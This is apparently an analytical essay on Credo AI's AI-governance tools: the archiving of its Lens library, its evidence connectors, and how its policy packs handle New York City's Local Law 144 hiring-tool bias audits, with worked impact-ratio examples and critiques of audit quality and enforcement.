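Credo AI no longer maintains Lens. According to Credo AI's GitHub page, the company archived the code on 18 December 2023, making it read-only. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, recorded a change on 13 June 2024, so the company presumably reopened the project for a time. By January 2025 the project was archived again, and its description began with a warning that it is "no longer maintained", without giving a reason.

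Puletti had hoped that outsiders would find errors in Lens and contribute new tests. Apart from an automated updating program, the release notes from version 1.0.1 to 1.1.8 list only five contributors, at least four of whom had "credo" in their usernames. Other users may have reported problems or adapted their own copies, but few seem to have added to the shared code.

The Apache 2.0 licence still lets anyone copy, use and repair Lens. Making it work with newer versions of Python will take some effort, because Lens 1.1.8 excluded Python 3.11, which came out in 2022, and Credo AI isn't updating the package. A newcomer might not realise this, since in April 2026 the OECD's catalogue entry, *Credo AI Lens*, still recommended an introductory demonstration without mentioning that the project had ended.

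### Gathering evidence in 2026

In October 2024, Credo AI launched connections to customers' existing tools. The platform can pull evidence from those tools and put it into reports.

A connection to Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a service for building AI applications, comes closest to the old arrangement with Lens. When the connection launched in May 2025, Credo AI said that developers would receive code for running tests suited to their use case, such as a test of whether a language model invents facts. The results then return to the platform, as in the loop that Puletti described, but with Microsoft's service in place of Lens.

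Customers can also write their own connections. In *Credo AI SDK 1.2*, Tripathi (2026) announced in August that other programs could now submit evidence through the company's current programming interface. Previously, they could only read it. Years earlier, Connect had let data scientists send in measurements and tables. The current interface also accepts files, dates and written answers, and it can export a log of who did what on the platform.

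On its 2026 product page, Credo AI also advertises AI agents that retrieve evidence, automated red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and tests for drift (a change in a model's data or behaviour over time). The company says its agents cut weeks of manual work to minutes, but the page includes no measurements to support this.

These connections cover more kinds of system than Lens did and require less work from engineers who already use the tools. But customers have lost a maintained set of tests, chosen by the company that wrote the policy packs, with code anyone could read. Puletti considered this openness essential and wrote that no trustworthy assessment tool "should exist without full transparency". Whether an outsider can inspect a test now depends on the tool that ran it. Two tools may also use the same name for measures they calculate differently, as happened with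 the choice between default and repayment in the credit example. A bank can reduce both problems by storing the test code, its version and its settings with each result, so that an auditor can run the test again.

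## What happens when a law becomes a policy pack?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have their automated hiring and promotion tools independently audited for bias every year. The law is a good test of policy packs because software can easily do its central calculation, but most of the other requirements depend on documents or legal judgment.

Shattuck spoke about the law in three Credo AI webinars. The first, *NYC Bias Audit* (2022), on 1 December, covered who the law applies to and how they could prepare. The second, two weeks later, discussed how employers could work with the vendors of their hiring tools. The third, *AI Bias Audit* (2023), on 26 January, covered changes to the draft rules. The city issued its final rules that April.

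### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023 after two delays. Under the law and rules, collected in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

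According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs done at a New York office, even part-time, and fully remote jobs associated with one. It also covers employment agencies in the city. Vendors are not required to have their tools audited, but they may commission audits for their customers to use.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. One gives the score 60 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent, so the law applies. The other reverses the weights and never lets the score overrule the interviewer, so it doesn't. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers'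 response to the law, criticises the freedom this definition gives them to decide whether they are covered. The example supports Shattuck's view that governance should follow the use case instead of the model.

### Calculations, documents and judgments

A policy pack for the law could divide an employer's duties like this:

| Duty | What the pack can ask for | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
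| Find out whether the law applies | Answers about how recruiters use the tool | Whether its output outweighs every other factor |
| Test for unequal selection | Selection rates and impact ratios | Which data to use, and whether there is enough |
| Use an independent auditor | The auditor's name and a signed statement | Whether the auditor's ties to the company disqualify it |
| Publish a summary | A completed report template and a web link | Whether candidates can easily find it |
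| Notify candidates | The notice and the date it went out | Whether it describes what the tool really assesses |

The first judgment matters most, because an employer that wrongly decides it is exempt will never apply the pack. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) advised employers to record every electronic tool they use in hiring, how they use it and what other methods they use to evaluate people. Credo AI's registry is well suited to keeping such records.

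### The required calculation

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio. This is the demographic parity ratio with the most selected group's rate as the denominator. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Selected | 200 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The women's ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The employer has to publish this ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer may keep using the tool unless another law, such as the city's ban on discrimination, prevents it. A pack that contained only this law's requirements could therefore mark them all as met even if the tool selected women at a third of the rate of men.

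A high ratio doesn't show that a tool is any good either. If a program picked applicants by lottery, its ratios would be close to 1.00 in a large sample. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs NYU's Center for Responsible AI, warned in NYU Tandon's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools* that weak audits could lead to "fairwashing", or official-looking approval for hiring programs little better than random choice.

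The auditor must repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The combinations matter because an overall ratio can hide a lower one for a subgroup. In the city's worked example, women overall have a ratio of 0.979, but Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789, because the tool selected 7 of the 17 in that group. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been about 0.90, so a single ratio from such a small group is weak evidence.

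The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the city's example, an auditor could leave out the only ratio below 0.8. The summary would still have to give the number of these women, their selection rate and the reason for the omission. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) argues that the city should abolish this exception because it can hide the groups most at risk. Publishing the ratio with a margin of error would meet that concern without presenting 17 applicants as strong evidence.

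### What a complete audit can miss

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose employer Eticas.ai sells its own software for Local Law 144 audits, also complained that the law has no data requirements. That isn't quite right, because auditors must rely on records of the tool's actual use if there are enough of them. But the rules don't limit where or when the records come from, so an audit could use old records from other cities.

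For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women do, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 14 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women, so the ratio at that cut-off is 0.43. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticised the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs.

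They collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8, and 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data could change a result. If the first example had another 100 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 150 out of 600, or 25 per cent, and their ratio to 0.63. If the tool had instead selected all 100 women, the women's rate would be 42 per cent, higher than the men's.

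Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that both cases are extreme. Allowing for such extremes, they found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. The figure was 28 per cent when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

About a sixth of the audit reports used test data instead of records from real hiring. Some audits used randomly generated scores for applicants, which can't show how the tool treats anyone.

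### AdeptID and the reinsurer

Credo AI's main evidence that its pack for the law works comes from AdeptID, a startup that makes job-matching software. *Local Law No. 144* (Doria, 2023) describes the process. Credo AI's policy staff decided that the law applied to AdeptID's tool, and the two companies built a custom pack that combined the legal requirements with AdeptID's own bias measures. AdeptID's data scientists ran the tests with Lens, and the platform produced a report. Credo AI's staff reviewed the report and recommended ways to reduce bias.

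When Doria's post appeared in February 2023, Credo AI had already updated the pack for the December 2022 draft rules. The final rules in April added requirements, such as counting applicants whose race or sex was unknown, so the pack would have needed another update.

Credo AI's *Beyond Compliance* reports that AdeptID met all of the pack's requirements in two months, "3x faster and cheaper" than with consultants. It doesn't give the consultants' time or price, or explain whether the comparison came from a quote, an earlier project or a guess. Pandologic, another hiring technology company, told the human resources association SHRM that an audit like its own could cost $20,000 to $75,000.

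OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024) describes an unnamed startup whose story matches AdeptID's, but it makes the stronger claim that the startup reached "full compliance" with the law itself within two months. Neither account mentions a regulator or court checking compliance. AdeptID's customers, as the employers, also had to publish the audit results and notify candidates themselves.

The OECD entry lists shortcomings of the self-reported demographic data the startup relied on. Some people don't answer because they value their privacy or fear discrimination, while others misunderstand the question or give the answer they think is expected. The data may also arrive late. An organisation could instead have staff or software infer people's characteristics, but according to the entry, this brings other errors and biases. New York doesn't allow inferred data in these audits.

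In an insurance case unrelated to Local Law 144, a reinsurer replaced its spreadsheets with custom policy packs. According to the OECD's *Credo AI Governance Platform* (2024), models then got through the company's risk and compliance process faster, and technical staff no longer had to write code for standard bias tests. The entry gives no hours, number of models or error rate. A useful study would time similar models before and after the change, and compare the platform with a cheaper fix, such as a shared test script and a better template. The reinsurer could compile the necessary data only once a quarter, so its bias tests used data that was a quarter old.

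### Could Credo AI act as the independent auditor?

Credo AI sold compliance software and also checked hiring tools. Sam Shaddox, head of legal at the recruitment software company SeekOut, had appeared with Shattuck in the second webinar. In March 2024 he told SHRM that Credo AI had audited SeekOut's AI features. One test examined whether searching SeekOut's candidate database for various job titles returned demographically representative results. Such a test may be useful, but Local Law 144 doesn't cover searches for people who haven't applied for a job.

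The city's rules require an auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgment. They disqualify one that has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't have an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either.

The rules don't specifically forbid an auditor from selling compliance software to the company it audits. They don't define a financial interest in a company, but the term usually means something like owning its shares. Credo AI could therefore probably audit a software customer, provided it had no part in the hiring tool itself. AdeptID's case is less clear, because if it changed its model on Credo AI's advice, someone could argue that Credo AI had helped develop the tool. Doria called Credo AI's work a "third-party review", so it may not have been meant as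 the audit the law requires.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of auditing under Local Law 144, accepts that a company can run its own tests and have an independent auditor verify the evidence. It warns that this offers less protection against rubber-stamping than having the auditor run the tests. The possible safeguards it lists include rules against auditors selling other services to the companies they audit.

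Before the city wrote its rules, Credo AI (2022) raised the same issue in comments to the city, signed by Singh. It asked whether a large accounting firm would have to separate its advice from its audits. It also warned of a conflict of interest if auditors wrote the rules for their own audits. The city reduced that conflict by prescribing the minimum calculations, but its rules don't directly address whether firms must separate advice from audits.

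In AdeptID's case, Credo AI interpreted the law, supplied the testing software and reviewed the report. If it had misread the law, the same mistake could have affected both the software and the review. An employer that wants stronger assurance could use the platform to collect evidence and hire an auditor unconnected to Credo AI to check it.

### Published audits and enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided theirs was exempt, and some may have emailed notices. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance.

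Official enforcement has done little to fill that gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city department had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

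The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

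A good policy pack could prevent some of the faults in published audits. In 86 per cent of audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. In 54 per cent, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Software could block any report with a missing date and calculate every ratio the same way, but it would do less about employers that never start an audit.

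### Do packs favour what is easy to measure?

An impact ratio is easy to put in a pack because it needs only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group. As Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out, nobody has to know which applicants would have done the job well. For the same reason, the ratio can't show whether the tool judges people's abilities accurately. It also leaves out what happens later, when managers interview the applicants and decide whom to hire.

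The law is partly to blame, since a pack has to follow the measures the law prescribes. In its 2022 comments, Credo AI called a bare check against the four-fifths rule "simplistic" and asked the city to add disability, age and sexual orientation to the audits. The final rules still require audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity. A company can add other measures to its pack, as AdeptID did, or require a written review of whether the tool assesses skills the job needs. But a review takes more work to judge than a number, so a busy manager may just check that somebody uploaded it.

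Shattuck replied to this kind of objection in November 2022, though she wasn't writing about Local Law 144. She compared turning principles into measurements with setting business targets, which can be "helpful and imperfect." A target may miss something important, and people should revise it when they later notice the omission.

This is a good reason to start with an imperfect measure. Without the required ratios, the women in the first example might never learn that the tool selected them less often than men. But Shattuck's comparison assumes that someone will notice when the measure fails. A shop that rewards its staff for the number of sales will soon notice if customers return the goods. An employer rarely gets such a signal about the applicants it rejected, and it has little reason to replace a measure that makes its tool look fair. It also can't drop the measure, because the law prescribes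 it and only the city can change it.

Her reply would be stronger if packs required evidence that could prove a measure wrong. For example, recruiters could interview a random sample of applicants the tool had rejected, without being told about the rejections, and count how many they would have hired.
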